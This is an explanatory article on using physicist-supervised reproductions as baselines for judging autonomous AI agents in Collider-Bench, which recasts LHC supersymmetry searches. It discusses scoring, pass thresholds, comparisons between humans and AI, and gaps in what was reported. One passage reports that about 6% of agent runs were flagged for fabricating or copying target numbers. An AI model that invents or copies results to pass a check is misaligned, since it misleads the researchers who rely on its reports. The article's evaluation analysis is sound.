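# Physicist-supervised reproductions as baselines for autonomous AI agents

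## What a supervised baseline is and what it is compared with

A supervised baseline is a result that a human expert gets by directing an AI agent, which researchers then compare with the results of agents working alone. In *COLLIDER-BENCH*, for example, Faroughy, Pang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents reproduce published analyses from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, and plotted the results as histograms. Grey shows the yields from the original paper, which are the numbers of collision events the experiment expected in each bin after applying its selection rules. Coloured lines show the autonomous agents' predictions, and a dark green line shows what a physicist and an agent predicted together, as a "non-autonomous reference".

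The green line is there because an agent's error is hard to interpret by itself. Collider-Bench measures error as the distance between the predicted and published histograms, divided by the size of the published one. A perfect match scores 0, and a prediction that is 30% too low in every bin scores 0.3. That score might be poor for a physicist inside the experiment with the full detector simulation, but it might be as good as any outsider manages with public software and a paper that leaves out details. The only way to judge an agent's score is for somebody else to do the same job with the same tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting how AI models do on tests of chemical and biological danger, has a similar requirement that developers report how people did on the test and any important differences in how they took it. If there is no human score, developers should offer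 another yardstick, such as the scores of earlier models.

### Agents, harnesses and people in the loop

Here, an agent is a language model that uses tools (files, a command line, specialist software) over many steps to finish a task. The harness is the software that runs the model's tool calls, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and harness together, and Faroughy and colleagues likewise treat each pairing as the system under test.

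In an autonomous run, no human intervenes between the opening prompt and the submission, but people set up the task beforehand. For Collider-Bench, they chose the paper, wrote the task description, fixed the histogram bins and installed the simulation software. The submission was whatever the output file contained when the agent stopped or time ran out.

"Human in the loop" is a much looser phrase. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role each leaves to its user. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, while a collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives direction and feedback while the agent leads. An approver says yes or no at certain points, and an observer watches and can shut the agent off. Most people would say that the first four are in the loop, though an operator may do nearly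 all the thinking and an approver almost none. The Collider-Bench physicist chose the next step and decided questions of physics while the agent wrote most of the code, which mixes the operator's role with the consultant's.

Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. The same model in the same harness can work alone or under supervision, so it makes sense to compare the two.

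### Reference values, baseline and ceiling

The benchmark scores every submission against reference values, which are the grey yields in the Collider-Bench plot. These values count as correct by convention. The particles are hypothetical, so the published yields are predictions from the experiment's simulation. An agent that reproduces them has matched the experiment's physicists' prediction of what such particles would look like in the detector.

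The baseline is the result that a physicist and an agent achieved together on the same task that the autonomous agent is given. The baseline has its own error, which was largest on one of the ten tasks, where the physicist and agent missed the reference values by 0.33.

The ceiling is the best result that the available tools allow. Outsiders have to simulate the detector with a fast, approximate program, because the full simulation is usually available only within the collaborations. Even a flawless recast (an outside reconstruction of a published search) would therefore probably leave some error, and nobody knows how much. The baseline gives only a lower bound on the ceiling, since the tools allow a result at least as good as the physicist's.

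A baseline can be lower than the best achievable score, though people easily mistake it for a ceiling. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which measured how well people answer questions about images, warns against this mistake. Its recommended human score comes from participants who read the question first and then look at the image for as long as they like. The paper calls this score "not a human ceiling", since people who could zoom in might do better. Each of the 20 models tested correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most of those participants got wrong.

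The same distinction applies to office tasks. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores the work on each task against about 19 criteria, which serve as the reference values. Experts who could use agents met 80.7% of the criteria, while the best autonomous agent met about 60%. The 80.7% is a supervised baseline, although the paper also calls it a "human baseline". The ceiling could be 100%, or lower if some of the criteria are faulty.

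A baseline can also prove that a task is possible. Anthropic recommends that test designers write a "reference solution" for each task, a known output that passes every check, to show that the task is solvable and the grading works. Despite its name, such a solution is closer to a baseline than to the reference values. The physicist's reproductions served this purpose for Collider-Bench, since Faroughy and colleagues had an expert and an agent solve every task before they tested any agent alone.

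### Four conditions and the differences between them

An expert, an agent, both or neither may work on a task, which makes four conditions. Collider-Bench covers some of them, and *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) covers more. *CentaurEval* tested 45 experienced developers and five language models on coding tasks, separately and together.

| Condition | Collider-Bench | CentaurEval, tasks passed |
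|---|---|---|
| Nobody | An empty submission, which scores an error of 1 | Not reported |
| Expert alone | Not reported | 18.89% |
| Agent alone | Three runs per task | 0.67% |
| Expert with agent | A supervised reproduction of each task | 31.11% |

The "nobody" row sets the zero point, and an agent can do worse than that. The weakest agent in Collider-Bench predicted far too many events on one task, and its average error there was above 1,000, which is worse than submitting nothing.

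The score of an expert working with an agent, minus the agent's score alone, estimates what the expert adds. In CentaurEval, that is 31.11 − 0.67, or 30.44 percentage points. Subtracting the expert's score alone instead estimates what the agent adds, which is 31.11 − 18.89, or 12.22 points. If the metric is an error, where lower is better, the subtraction is reversed. The two differences are not shares of the pair's score, since they sum to 42.66 points, more than the score itself. This happens because the pair passed more tasks than the expert's and agent's separate totals combined, and each difference counts that surplus in full. Dividing the credit between them therefore requires a further rule.

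The 30 points should also be treated with caution, because a human is bound to look valuable on tasks chosen for being hard for models. Luo and colleagues wanted tasks that call for collaboration, so they kept a task template only if a standard model solved at most 5% of the sample tasks made from it and each of several leading models solved at most 10%.

Either difference can be negative. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) describe an experiment in which people classified items with the help of an AI system's predictions. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%, which is 14 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%, which is 9 points better than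 people alone and 17 points better than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it.

The 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone calls the gain of a human-AI combination over the human alone "augmentation", and its gain over the better of the two alone "synergy". Across 106 experiments, augmentation averaged 0.64 standard deviations and synergy averaged −0.23. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a larger review of generative AI only, carried out by AI agents, found 0.53 for augmentation and −0.35 for synergy. In nearly all the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing an AI's suggestion. A physicist steering an agent through hours of simulation is doing something quite different, so it would be rash to apply the averages there. Still, the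 negative synergy suggests that a supervised baseline won't necessarily beat the agent alone. If agents become better than physicists at recasting, a physicist's corrections could start to reduce accuracy.

Few studies test people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Of the 1,955 effect sizes in the 2026 review, only 171 come from comparisons that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether people improve on what the AI does alone. Collider-Bench did not test physicists working unaided, so its results bear on what the expert adds but not on how much the agent helps the expert.

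Each gap suits the question its researchers were asking. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) distinguish between whether an AI can do a task instead of a human and how much more a human can achieve with an AI. They want the field to put more effort into the second question. Under this distinction, a supervised baseline is an odd hybrid, because a physicist and an AI produce it together, but researchers use it to judge how close an agent has come to working without supervision.

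### What has to be equal

All these readings hold only if everything else is equal. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework for experiments that give AI access to some participants at random, discusses this as internal validity, which is whether the difference in results can be credited to the AI. Its remedies include keeping the same model version throughout the study and checking whether participants in the no-AI group use AI anyway. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) adds that people should get the same instructions, response format and tools as the system they are compared with.

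Time is an obvious thing to check when comparing a supervised baseline with an autonomous agent. Agents in Collider-Bench had 2.5 hours per task, and an expert who can return to a problem the next day is doing a different job. Computing power matters too, because more processors allow more simulated events in the same time, or a rerun after a mistake. Each autonomous run had 128 processor cores. Even so, Faroughy and colleagues describe a run in which the agent found and patched an error in its detector simulation, but the corrected version did not finish in time, so the agent submitted the yields from the faulty first pass.

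The comparison also depends on the number of attempts. An agent that succeeds at a task half the time has an 87.5% chance of at least one success in three tries. The coloured lines in the Collider-Bench plot show each agent's best run of three, which overstates the agents' typical performance, although the paper's average errors are not based on the best run alone. Supervised work also includes retries, because an expert who dislikes a result can have the agent redo it.

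The model version should match too. The physicist worked with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, so the cleanest comparison is with Opus 4.7 running alone in Claude Code. Comparing the supervised baseline with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex changes both the model and whether a physicist is involved. The problem grows as the baseline ages. When a newer agent matches an old supervised baseline, the better model may have made up for the missing expert, who might still add just as much to the new model.

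The most important difference between the supervised and autonomous runs is probably that the physicist could see the target values. Autonomous runs had no access to the scoring targets, and their instructions forbade copying yields from public records. The supervised workflow included a comparison with the reference values, after which the physicist could judge whether a discrepancy came from detector modelling or from a bug. Someone who sees that a total is off by a factor of two knows to look for a missing factor of two. An agent alone might also find it if given the same feedback. Without an autonomous run that includes this feedback, the gap between supervised and autonomous results combines the effect of the physicist's judgement with the effect of having seen the target.

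The conditions under which people are tested can change whether a model beats them. Kang and colleagues found that 13 of their 20 models beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but on the same questions only 6 of the 20 beat people who read the question first and took as long as they wanted. Of the 101 reports they reviewed on benchmarks of this kind, 52 had no human baseline, and only one of the other 49 stated a time limit.

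A fair comparison of a physicist's work with and without an agent is hard to make, because a physicist who has reproduced an analysis with an agent knows where the pitfalls are and can no longer attempt it fresh. Luo and colleagues can generate new tasks from their templates, and they tested the same developers with and without AI. A published collider search cannot be varied this way, so testing how a physicist does without an agent would take a second physicist, and the comparison would then also reflect differences between the two people.

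### Why reproduction suits the comparison

When the task is to reproduce a published analysis, the expert, the agent and the two working together all have to arrive at the same histogram, so their results can be scored with a formula, without anyone's opinion of their quality. Physicists also do this task in their own research. Before testing a new theory against an old search, they check that their reconstruction reproduces a signal the experiment already studied. Faroughy and colleagues regard this check as the hardest step in recasting.

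Since the known answers may be in the paper or in public records, an agent can copy them, so Faroughy and colleagues had another language model inspect the record of each run. It flagged about 6% of 364 runs as fabricated, a label that covers both invented and copied numbers. The researchers also kept only searches that an outside expert could reasonably hope to reproduce with public tools, so the results provide little evidence about searches where those tools fall well short.

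Reproduction also leaves out the choice of a question. Each Collider-Bench task specifies the paper, the hypothetical signal, the quantity to plot and the bins. Luo and colleagues similarly complain that most coding benchmarks start from a perfectly defined problem and skip the work of defining it. Deciding which search is worth recasting, or which new theory to test with it, may be the most valuable thing a physicist does in a month. Both the agent alone and the supervised pair are given that decision, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure the expert's skill at making it.

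## How Collider-Bench builds its physicist-in-the-loop baseline

Physicists recast published searches to test more theories, because an experiment tests only a few itself. At the Large Hadron Collider, two beams of protons collide inside detectors such as CMS, and physicists call the record of one collision an event. A search for new particles starts with rules that events containing a hypothetical particle would often satisfy and ordinary events rarely would, such as "at least one energetic photon and a large momentum imbalance". The experiment's physicists count the events that pass and compare the count with what known physics predicts. A large excess may indicate a new particle. If there is no excess, they can rule out theories that predict one.

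The workshop report *Les Houches 2019 Physics at TeV Colliders* (2020) points out that quite different theories can leave similar traces in a detector, so the same counts could test many theories that the experimenters never considered. To test each one, an outsider needs only one more number, an estimate of how many events the theory would have added to the count. Making this estimate is called recasting.

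The quick way to test a new theory is to break it into simple pieces and compare them with a database of published limits. *Accelerating Discovery* (2026) lists a program that does this, SModelS, in a survey of public tools. Collider-Bench uses a slower method, which *BSM Developments and Tools* (2021) calls fast simulation. This method simulates the collisions, models the detector, and then applies the search's rules. Several public programs can do this for searches that somebody has already coded. *BSM Developments and Tools* reports that recasting tools agreed closely when physicists compared them on one CMS search. That is encouraging, but tools that share an approximation can agree with each other and still differ from the experiment.

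Experiments sometimes supply the code for an analysis, as CMS did with *Search for soft unclustered energy patterns* (2026). It released a working version of its selection for outsiders, with step-by-step instructions for running other signals through it, and validated the workflow with simulated signals. Collider-Bench tasks start from a PDF, so whoever attempts one has to work out the code from the text.

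### From a paper to a histogram

The supervised reproductions used the same public programs as the autonomous runs. One of the ten tasks, taken from a CMS search for events with photons and missing momentum, shows what each program does. The hypothetical signal is a pair of gluinos, the heavy partners that the theory of supersymmetry predicts for gluons, which bind quarks together. Each gluino has a mass of 1,750 GeV, almost 1,900 times that of a proton, and decays through a 1,700 GeV intermediate particle to a massless one that escapes the detector. The task is to predict how many such events CMS would have counted in each of four bins.

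The work begins with reading the paper for the rules of the search, including what counts as a photon. MadGraph then simulates the collision by generating random events in which two protons produce a pair of gluinos, and records the energies and directions of the outgoing particles. It needs the right masses and a file defining the new particles and their interactions. If either is wrong, the simulation still runs cleanly but models the wrong theory.

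Pythia then simulates how quarks and gluons radiate more quarks and gluons, which bind into composite particles called hadrons. An energetic quark therefore shows up in the detector as a narrow spray of hadrons, called a jet.

Delphes uses simple formulas to approximate the detector's response, such as how often the detector misses a photon or how badly it mismeasures a jet. Its output includes the missing transverse momentum, which is an imbalance in momentum at right angles to the beams. The protons arrive with almost no transverse momentum, so the transverse momenta of everything that comes out should cancel, and an imbalance suggests that something escaped unseen. The simulation therefore has to be set up with the right particles invisible. The autonomous run that submitted yields from a faulty first pass got this wrong by treating an invisible particle as visible.

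The detector step matters more for some searches than for others. When Faroughy and colleagues removed GPT-5.5's access to Delphes, it wrote its own rough detector models in Python. It did about as well as before on several tasks, but clearly worse on the four tasks from one photon search.

After the detector step, the agent turns the paper's description of the selection into code. Faroughy and colleagues illustrate this with a published photon selection. It requires at least one photon with transverse momentum above 100 GeV in the central part of the detector, and the photon must not lie within 0.3 radians of the missing momentum or of the opposite direction. The code lists the photons that meet the momentum and position requirements and rejects the event if there are none. It then takes the photon with the largest transverse momentum and rejects the event if the angle between that photon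 and the missing momentum is within 0.3 of zero or π.

Most of this is mechanical, but one decision isn't specified in the text. The published sentence refers to "the photon", but an event can have two. The code tests only the one with the largest transverse momentum. Someone else might reject the event if any photon fails the test, or keep it if any photon passes, which would change the counts for signals that tend to produce two photons. The code also starts from a ready-made list of photons, so it treats a photon in Delphes as equivalent to a photon in the CMS analysis. The task files include CMS's public detector efficiency maps to help with this.

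The surviving events then go into a histogram. In the gluino task, it plots the missing transverse momentum plus the transverse momenta of all the photons. The last bin nominally runs from 1,300 to 1,600 GeV, but the instructions require it to include every event above 1,300 GeV. An ordinary histogram function would drop the events above 1,600 GeV without warning.

The last step, normalisation, turns counts of simulated events into the number of events that CMS would have recorded. Faroughy and colleagues give the formula, which in plain notation is:

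yield in bin k ≈ L × σ × β × (Aε)ₖ

L is the integrated luminosity, a measure of how much collision data the experiment collected. σ is the cross section, a measure of how often protons produce the signal. β is the branching fraction, the probability that the new particles decay in the relevant way. (Aε)ₖ is acceptance times efficiency, the fraction of generated events that pass every rule and land in bin k. If all simulated events count equally, this fraction is the number of events in the bin divided by the number generated.

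All ten tasks use a luminosity of 35.9 inverse femtobarns, which gives a number of events when multiplied by a cross section in femtobarns. As an invented example, suppose the cross section is 10 femtobarns, the branching fraction is 0.5, and 1,000 of 50,000 simulated events land in the bin. The yield is then 35.9 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.02, or about 3.6 events.

Luminosity, cross section and branching fraction are the same for every bin, so a mistake in any of them scales the whole histogram by the same factor. Even if the agent reads every rule of the search correctly and gets the shape exactly right, doubling the correct total gives an error of 1, the same as an empty submission.

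Such mistakes are easy to make. MadGraph's cross section is usually a first approximation, while experiments often normalise to a more precise calculation, so the toolkit includes another program, Prospino, to compute the correction. The branching fraction β can be misapplied in two ways, both of which leave the histogram looking reasonable. If the simulation already lets the particles decay in every possible way, multiplying by β counts the probability twice. If the simulation forces them all to decay in one way, leaving β out makes the yield too large.

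### Ten tasks from four searches

All the tasks come from CMS searches for supersymmetry in the same set of collisions. The codes in the table are standard names for simplified models, each describing one way for new particles to appear and decay.

| CMS search | Events selected | Hypothetical signals | Quantity plotted | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUS-16-034 | Leptons and jets | TChiWZ | Missing transverse momentum | 1 |
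| SUS-16-046 | Photons | T5Wg, TChiWg | Missing plus photon transverse momentum | 2 |
| SUS-16-047 | Photons | T5Wg and T6gg, each with low and high total activity | Missing transverse momentum | 4 |
| SUS-16-051 | One lepton | T2tt, compressed T2tt, T2bW | Missing transverse momentum | 3 |

Faroughy and colleagues chose searches by two criteria. First, an outside expert had to be able to reproduce the search, which ruled out papers that describe their rules too vaguely and analyses that depend heavily on the experiment's internal software or need too much computing. Second, the search needed reference values, either published numbers or a plot from which someone could read them reliably.

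The source of the reference values is not entirely clear. Faroughy and colleagues describe them as published results in the plots and the selection criteria, but their formal definition of a task says the values come from "curated reference recasts or public validation records", depending on the task. The difference matters for the baseline because an outsider's recast probably relies on the same kind of approximate detector model as the physicist's reproduction, so the two would agree more easily than either would with CMS's full simulation.

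Each task also covers only part of a search. A full analysis must estimate how many events known physics would produce and then test whether the data contain an excess, whereas a Collider-Bench task requires only the signal yields. In the conference talk *ColliderBench*, Palacios Schweitzer (2026), one of the benchmark's developers, describes the aim as reproducing "parts of" experimental analyses, which is more exact than the original paper's wording. In August, another developer, Shih (2026), presented the same ten tasks in *Adventures with Agentic AI (in particle physics)* and announced that a second version would draw on hundreds more.

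Tasks from one search share most of their rules, which helps Faroughy and colleagues tell a misreading of the paper from a mistake about a particular signal. It also means that the ten supervised reproductions are not independent. A physicist who works out what counts as a photon in SUS-16-047 can use the answer in four tasks. Each autonomous run starts in an empty workspace with no access to earlier runs, but Faroughy and colleagues do not say whether the physicist reused code between tasks.

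### Who did what

For the baseline, a physicist worked through these steps with Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. Faroughy and colleagues call the human role "supervisory rather than implementational". The agent wrote most of the analysis code, including the loops that apply the selection, the plotting scripts, the cross-section lookups and the tables of how many events survive each rule. The physicist supplied the next step of the analysis, checked whether the results were physically plausible, and stepped in on decisions about object definitions, cross sections, event weights and the causes of discrepancies.

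Object definitions, cross sections and event weights feed directly into the yield formula. Object definitions, such as what counts as a photon, change the fraction of events that pass. The choice of cross section changes σ. Event weights determine how much each simulated event contributes to the total, so a wrong weight can make a histogram wrong even when the event selection is correct.

When the physicist judges the cause of a discrepancy, they also decide whether the reproduction is finished. Suppose the agent's histogram is 20% below the reference values. If the physicist attributes the gap to the Delphes detector model, work stops and the baseline has an error of about 0.2. If they suspect a bug, the agent looks for it, and the error may shrink. The baseline's error therefore depends partly on the physicist's patience and on what they were willing to attribute to the detector model.

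Lines of code are a poor measure of how much the physicist and the agent each contributed. A remark from the physicist such as "use the higher-order cross section" takes a few seconds and can correct every bin, while the agent may write hundreds of lines of plotting code that don't change the score. But the physicist's decisions aren't all evidence that the agent lacked something, because when an expert gives the next step, we can't tell whether the agent would have taken it unprompted. Autonomous agents get only a rough outline, which tells them to generate events, read the paper, apply its rules and fill the histogram.

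Faroughy and colleagues conclude that the agent can do much of the coding and that the bottleneck is often scientific judgement, especially about conventions and normalisation. This fits the pipeline, where the ambiguous points mostly call for such judgement, and the trouble that autonomous agents had with normalisation. However, they describe the supervised sessions only in general terms and do not report how often the physicist corrected the agent or how much each correction changed the result.

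Shih describes supervision more vividly, but in two other projects, on simplifying the equations of particle physics. Claude Code wrote and ran all the code and made all the plots, and it was "insanely fast but made tons of mistakes and kept forgetting things". In Shih's view, the projects would have failed without constant close supervision and detailed cross-checks. If the Collider-Bench sessions were similar, "supervisory" could mean a great deal of work.

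Having physicists supervise AI agents is not unusual in particle physics. *Using Agentic AI Without Losing the Physics* (Badea and Bossi, 2026) describes a measurement that AI agents carried out under the direction of expert physicists, using archived data from an earlier CERN collider. The measurement was the goal of that work, whereas Collider-Bench uses its result as a baseline for other agents, so readers need to know much more about how the physicist and agent reached it.

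### Four jobs for one set of reproductions

The supervised reproductions serve as proof that each task is possible. One success is enough for that, however long the physicist took or however often the agent started again. Seeing the reference values matters, though. Someone who tries several defensible cross sections and keeps the one that fits has shown that a match is possible, but not that a careful reader could find it without the answer, as the autonomous agents must. Faroughy and colleagues do not say how the physicist settled such choices.

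The reproductions also supplied the difficulty grades, from one star to three. The three tasks from the single-lepton search share a paper and a plotted quantity but cover the whole range, with one star for T2tt, two for T2bW, and three for the compressed version of T2tt. In a compressed signal, the decaying particle is not much heavier than what it decays into, so the decay products get little energy and fewer events tend to pass the selection rules.

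It isn't clear what determines a task's star rating. It could be the final error, the hours spent or the number of corrections, and these could easily give different ratings. If the agent made a disastrous mistake that the physicist fixed in one sentence, the task might seem easy to the pair but be nearly impossible for the agent alone. On the dataset's public page, Faroughy and colleagues call the grades "rough", which seems fair.

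The baseline's most important use is to set the pass threshold. Faroughy and colleagues used the largest error among the supervised reproductions, 0.33, as the threshold for all ten tasks. They call this deliberately lenient, since an agent only has to match the physicist's weakest result. An agent can therefore pass a task on which the physicist did far better. If the supervised error on some task were 0.05, an agent would still pass with an error of 0.30, six times as large.

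A threshold set this way depends entirely on the worst reproduction. Another day's work on that task might have lowered the threshold for all ten tasks. Because the threshold is a maximum, adding tasks can raise it but never lower it. If the second version has hundreds of tasks and keeps the same rule, a single poor reproduction could make the test very easy. The rule also guarantees that the physicist passes every task, so a perfect pass rate for the baseline would not be evidence of the physicist's skill.

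Faroughy and colleagues plot the supervised results as a dark green line for all ten tasks, and again in a set of plots where they rescale every histogram to the same total so that only the shapes differ. From the line, a reader can see whether the physicist's prediction was low everywhere or wrong in one bin, which a single error figure wouldn't show. But with only one line per task, readers can't tell how much the result would have changed if the physicist had started again or if another physicist had done the work.

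### What the labels tell a reader

Faroughy and colleagues use several names for the baseline. "Physicist-in-the-loop" is the most informative about the person's expertise, but it is less clear about their role. Many readers take someone "in the loop" to be watching over a process that mostly runs itself, whereas this physicist chose the steps. Shih's slides use "human-in-the-loop", which has the same problem and also leaves out the expertise. In the same field, Schmal and Schiller (2026), in *Agentic Re-Casting using Agentic Re-Simulations*, use "physicist-in-the-loop" for a way of updating a large physics analysis with agents, where the physicist is part of the method and the result is not used to grade an autonomous system.

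"Supervised reproduction" describes the work better because it names both the task and the oversight. The term may confuse machine learning readers, since "supervised learning" means training a model on examples with known answers. The physicist did know the answers here, but the work involved no training.

The plot captions label the green line "Non-autonomous reference", which helps readers avoid treating it as another competing agent. But the word "reference" is ambiguous, because Faroughy and colleagues also call the target numbers "reference yields" and show them in grey on the same plots. A hurried reader could mistake the green line for the correct answer, and the abstract's phrase "physicist-in-the-loop solution" makes that mistake easier. "Baseline" is ambiguous too, because the benchmark comes with a "baseline agent", a simple autonomous program unrelated to the physicist.

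All of these names leave out the model and the physicist's access to the target, the two facts readers most need when comparing the green line with the others. A caption such as "Opus 4.7 directed by a physicist who could see the published yields" would be clumsy, but it would include both.

### What is missing from the record

Faroughy and colleagues document the autonomous runs in much more detail than the supervised ones.

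| | Autonomous runs | Supervised baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | Six named models in named harnesses | Opus 4.7 in Claude Code with "a domain expert" |
| Attempts per task | Three | Not reported |
| Time | Limit of 2.5 hours; Opus 4.7 averaged about 40 minutes | Not reported |
| Cost of the model | Opus 4.7 averaged $14.21 | Not reported |
| Error on each task | Mean and spread for each model | Only the largest, 0.33 |
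| Record of the session | Commands, tool calls and outputs | Not reported |

"A domain expert" could mean one person who did all ten tasks or several people who shared them. If several did, some of the differences in difficulty between tasks may be differences between physicists. The unreported hours matter even more, because a physicist who needed an afternoon per task could produce the same green line as one who needed two weeks, but the two cases would support very different conclusions about how far agents are from working alone.

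The number of attempts is harder to define for supervised work, where a session may have no clear end. A more useful figure would be how many times the physicist and agent changed something after comparing their histogram with the reference values. Readers could get that figure from an intervention log, which records each human message or decision and when it came. The log would also show what the agent got wrong before anyone corrected it. Researchers kept records of human input in two other physics projects, SHARP and CLAX-PT, so keeping such a log is practical.

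The errors on individual tasks are the easiest missing results to add, because Faroughy and colleagues must have computed them to find the largest. Without them, readers can compare an agent with the physicist on a particular task only by reading the green line off the plot and calculating the error by hand.

The published materials do not point to these records anywhere else. On the dataset's public page, Faroughy and colleagues list the contents of the companion code repository as the harness, the scorer and the hidden reference values. The paper's list of what comes with the benchmark adds the software environment, the language model that checks for fabricated results, and the simple baseline agent. Neither list mentions transcripts of the supervised sessions or a log of interventions, though both lists may be incomplete. Shih mentions the baseline in only one line of the August slides,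 reporting that no agent beat it.

Some of this could be reported briefly. A later paper, *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026), which tested an agent on a multistep analysis for a proposed collider, explains in one sentence that there was no technical barrier on access to information, so readers should not treat the test as formally blind. It would be even more useful for Collider-Bench to report two errors per task, one from when the physicist first compared the histogram with the reference values and one from the end. The difference would show how much the reproduction improved once the physicist could see the answer.

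## What the Collider-Bench comparison shows

Faroughy and colleagues ran each of six agents three times on each of the ten tasks, allowing 2.5 hours and 128 processor cores per run. They conclude that "on average no agent reliably beats the physicist-in-the-loop solution". Their results support this, but much of the agents' error comes from getting the total number of events wrong, and the physicist could see the right total.

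### How the scoring works

The relative L2 error turns the misses in all the bins into one number. If ŷₖ is the predicted yield in bin k and yₖ is the reference yield, then:

error = √[ Σ(ŷₖ − yₖ)² / Σyₖ² ]

The fullest bins count most, because the formula squares each miss. Suppose the reference yields in four bins are 10, 5, 2 and 1 events. Their squares add up to 130, whose square root is 11.4. An agent that predicts 8 events in the first bin and gets the rest right has an error of 2/11.4, or 0.18. An agent that is wrong only in the last bin, where it predicts no events, has an error of 1/11.4, or 0.09. Faroughy and colleagues think this weighting suits the checking of a recast, where the bulk of the events usually matters more than small fluctuations in sparse bins. But in many searches a new particle would stand out most in the sparse bins at high missing momentum, because ordinary events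 rarely reach them, and an agent could pass while being badly wrong in those bins.

If a histogram has the right shape but the wrong total, every predicted yield is r times the reference yield yₖ. The miss in each bin is then (r − 1)yₖ, the yields cancel, and the error is |r − 1|. A total that is 20% too low or too high gives an error of 0.2.

For larger mistakes, an underestimate gives a much smaller error than an overestimate by the same factor. A total 12 times too small gives an error of 0.92, while one 12 times too large gives an error of 11. An error just below 1 can therefore look better than it is. On the T5Wg task from SUS-16-046, DeepSeek-V4 had a mean error of 0.99, so it probably predicted about 1% of the right number of events, although the shape of its histogram was fairly good.

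The pass threshold is 0.33, the physicist's worst error, so an agent that reproduces the shape perfectly passes if its total is between 67% and 133% of the reference.

### Which tasks the agents passed

Faroughy and colleagues publish each agent's mean error on each task. They also publish a shape error, which they calculate after rescaling both histograms to the same total, so mistakes in the total don't affect it. The table counts the tasks on which each of these means was below 0.33.

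| Agent | Harness | Tasks passed on mean error | Tasks with mean shape error below 0.33 | Average run | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 3 | 7 | 34 minutes | $10.71 |
| Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 2 | 7 | 40 minutes | $14.21 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 1 | 5 | 66 minutes | $7.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex | 0 | 5 | 52 minutes | $3.66 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | ForgeCode | 0 | 4 | 102 minutes | $0.89 |
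| Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 0 | 0 | 18 minutes | $1.09 |

These are counts from means. Faroughy and colleagues plot their own pass rates, which may differ if they treat each run separately.

The six passes cover only four tasks. No agent passed any of the four tasks from the photon search SUS-16-047, and none passed T2tt or its compressed version. The physicist's difficulty grades don't predict these failures well. Opus 4.7 passed T2bW, which has two stars, but no agent passed T2tt, which has one star, for easy.

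A few simple checks support the headline conclusion. GPT-5.5's errors average 0.47 over the ten tasks. The supervised baseline's errors are all 0.33 or lower, so their average must be too. Opus 4.7 averages 1.65, but most of that comes from one task with a very large error. Its median error is about 0.51, close to GPT-5.5's 0.46. An agent may well have beaten the physicist on an individual task. For instance, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.13 on T5Wg from SUS-16-046, but there is no published supervised error for that task.

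The threshold doesn't matter much either. Faroughy and colleagues already consider it lenient, and raising it to 0.5 would give GPT-5.5 six passes and Opus 4.7 four, still well short of ten. Lowering it to 0.2 would leave each model with one pass, but the physicist might lose some passes too.

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 sometimes passed tasks that they failed on average. On TChiWg, Opus 4.7's three errors had a mean of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 0.39. If all three had been above 0.33, their standard deviation could have been at most about 0.28 (with errors of roughly 0.33, 0.33 and 0.81), so at least one run must have passed. By the same reasoning, Opus 4.7 had at least one passing run on five tasks, and GPT-5.5 on at least four. The agents therefore fall short of the supervised baseline partly because they are less reliable. An expert who can recognise and discard bad runs would improve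 on the average even without correcting any physics.

### When only the total is wrong

An agent's shape error is what its full error would be if its total were exactly right and nothing else changed. The difference between the full-error and shape-error columns below therefore shows how much of each agent's error a correct total would remove.

| Task | Opus 4.7, full error | Opus 4.7, shape error | GPT-5.5, full error | GPT-5.5, shape error |
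|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUS-16-034, TChiWZ | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| SUS-16-046, T5Wg | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| SUS-16-046, TChiWg | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| SUS-16-047, T5Wg, high activity | 1.43 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| SUS-16-047, T5Wg, low activity | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| SUS-16-047, T6gg, high activity | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| SUS-16-047, T6gg, low activity | 11.3 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
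| SUS-16-051, T2tt | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| SUS-16-051, T2tt, compressed | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| SUS-16-051, T2bW | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

With correct totals, Opus 4.7 alone would have passed seven tasks instead of two. The supervised baseline, which used the same model in the same harness, passed ten. Fixing the totals would therefore have been enough for five of the eight tasks that Opus 4.7 passed only with a physicist's supervision.

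The most dramatic case is T6gg with low activity, where the selected events have relatively little total transverse momentum. Working alone, Opus 4.7 got the shape almost exactly right, with an error of 0.04, but its full error was 11.3. By the |r − 1| rule, its total was about 12 times too large. The supervised pair kept the error within 0.33 on the same task and found it easy, with a difficulty rating of one star. Judging from the scores, one normalisation check could have closed nearly the whole gap, but Faroughy and colleagues have not published a log of what the physicist did.

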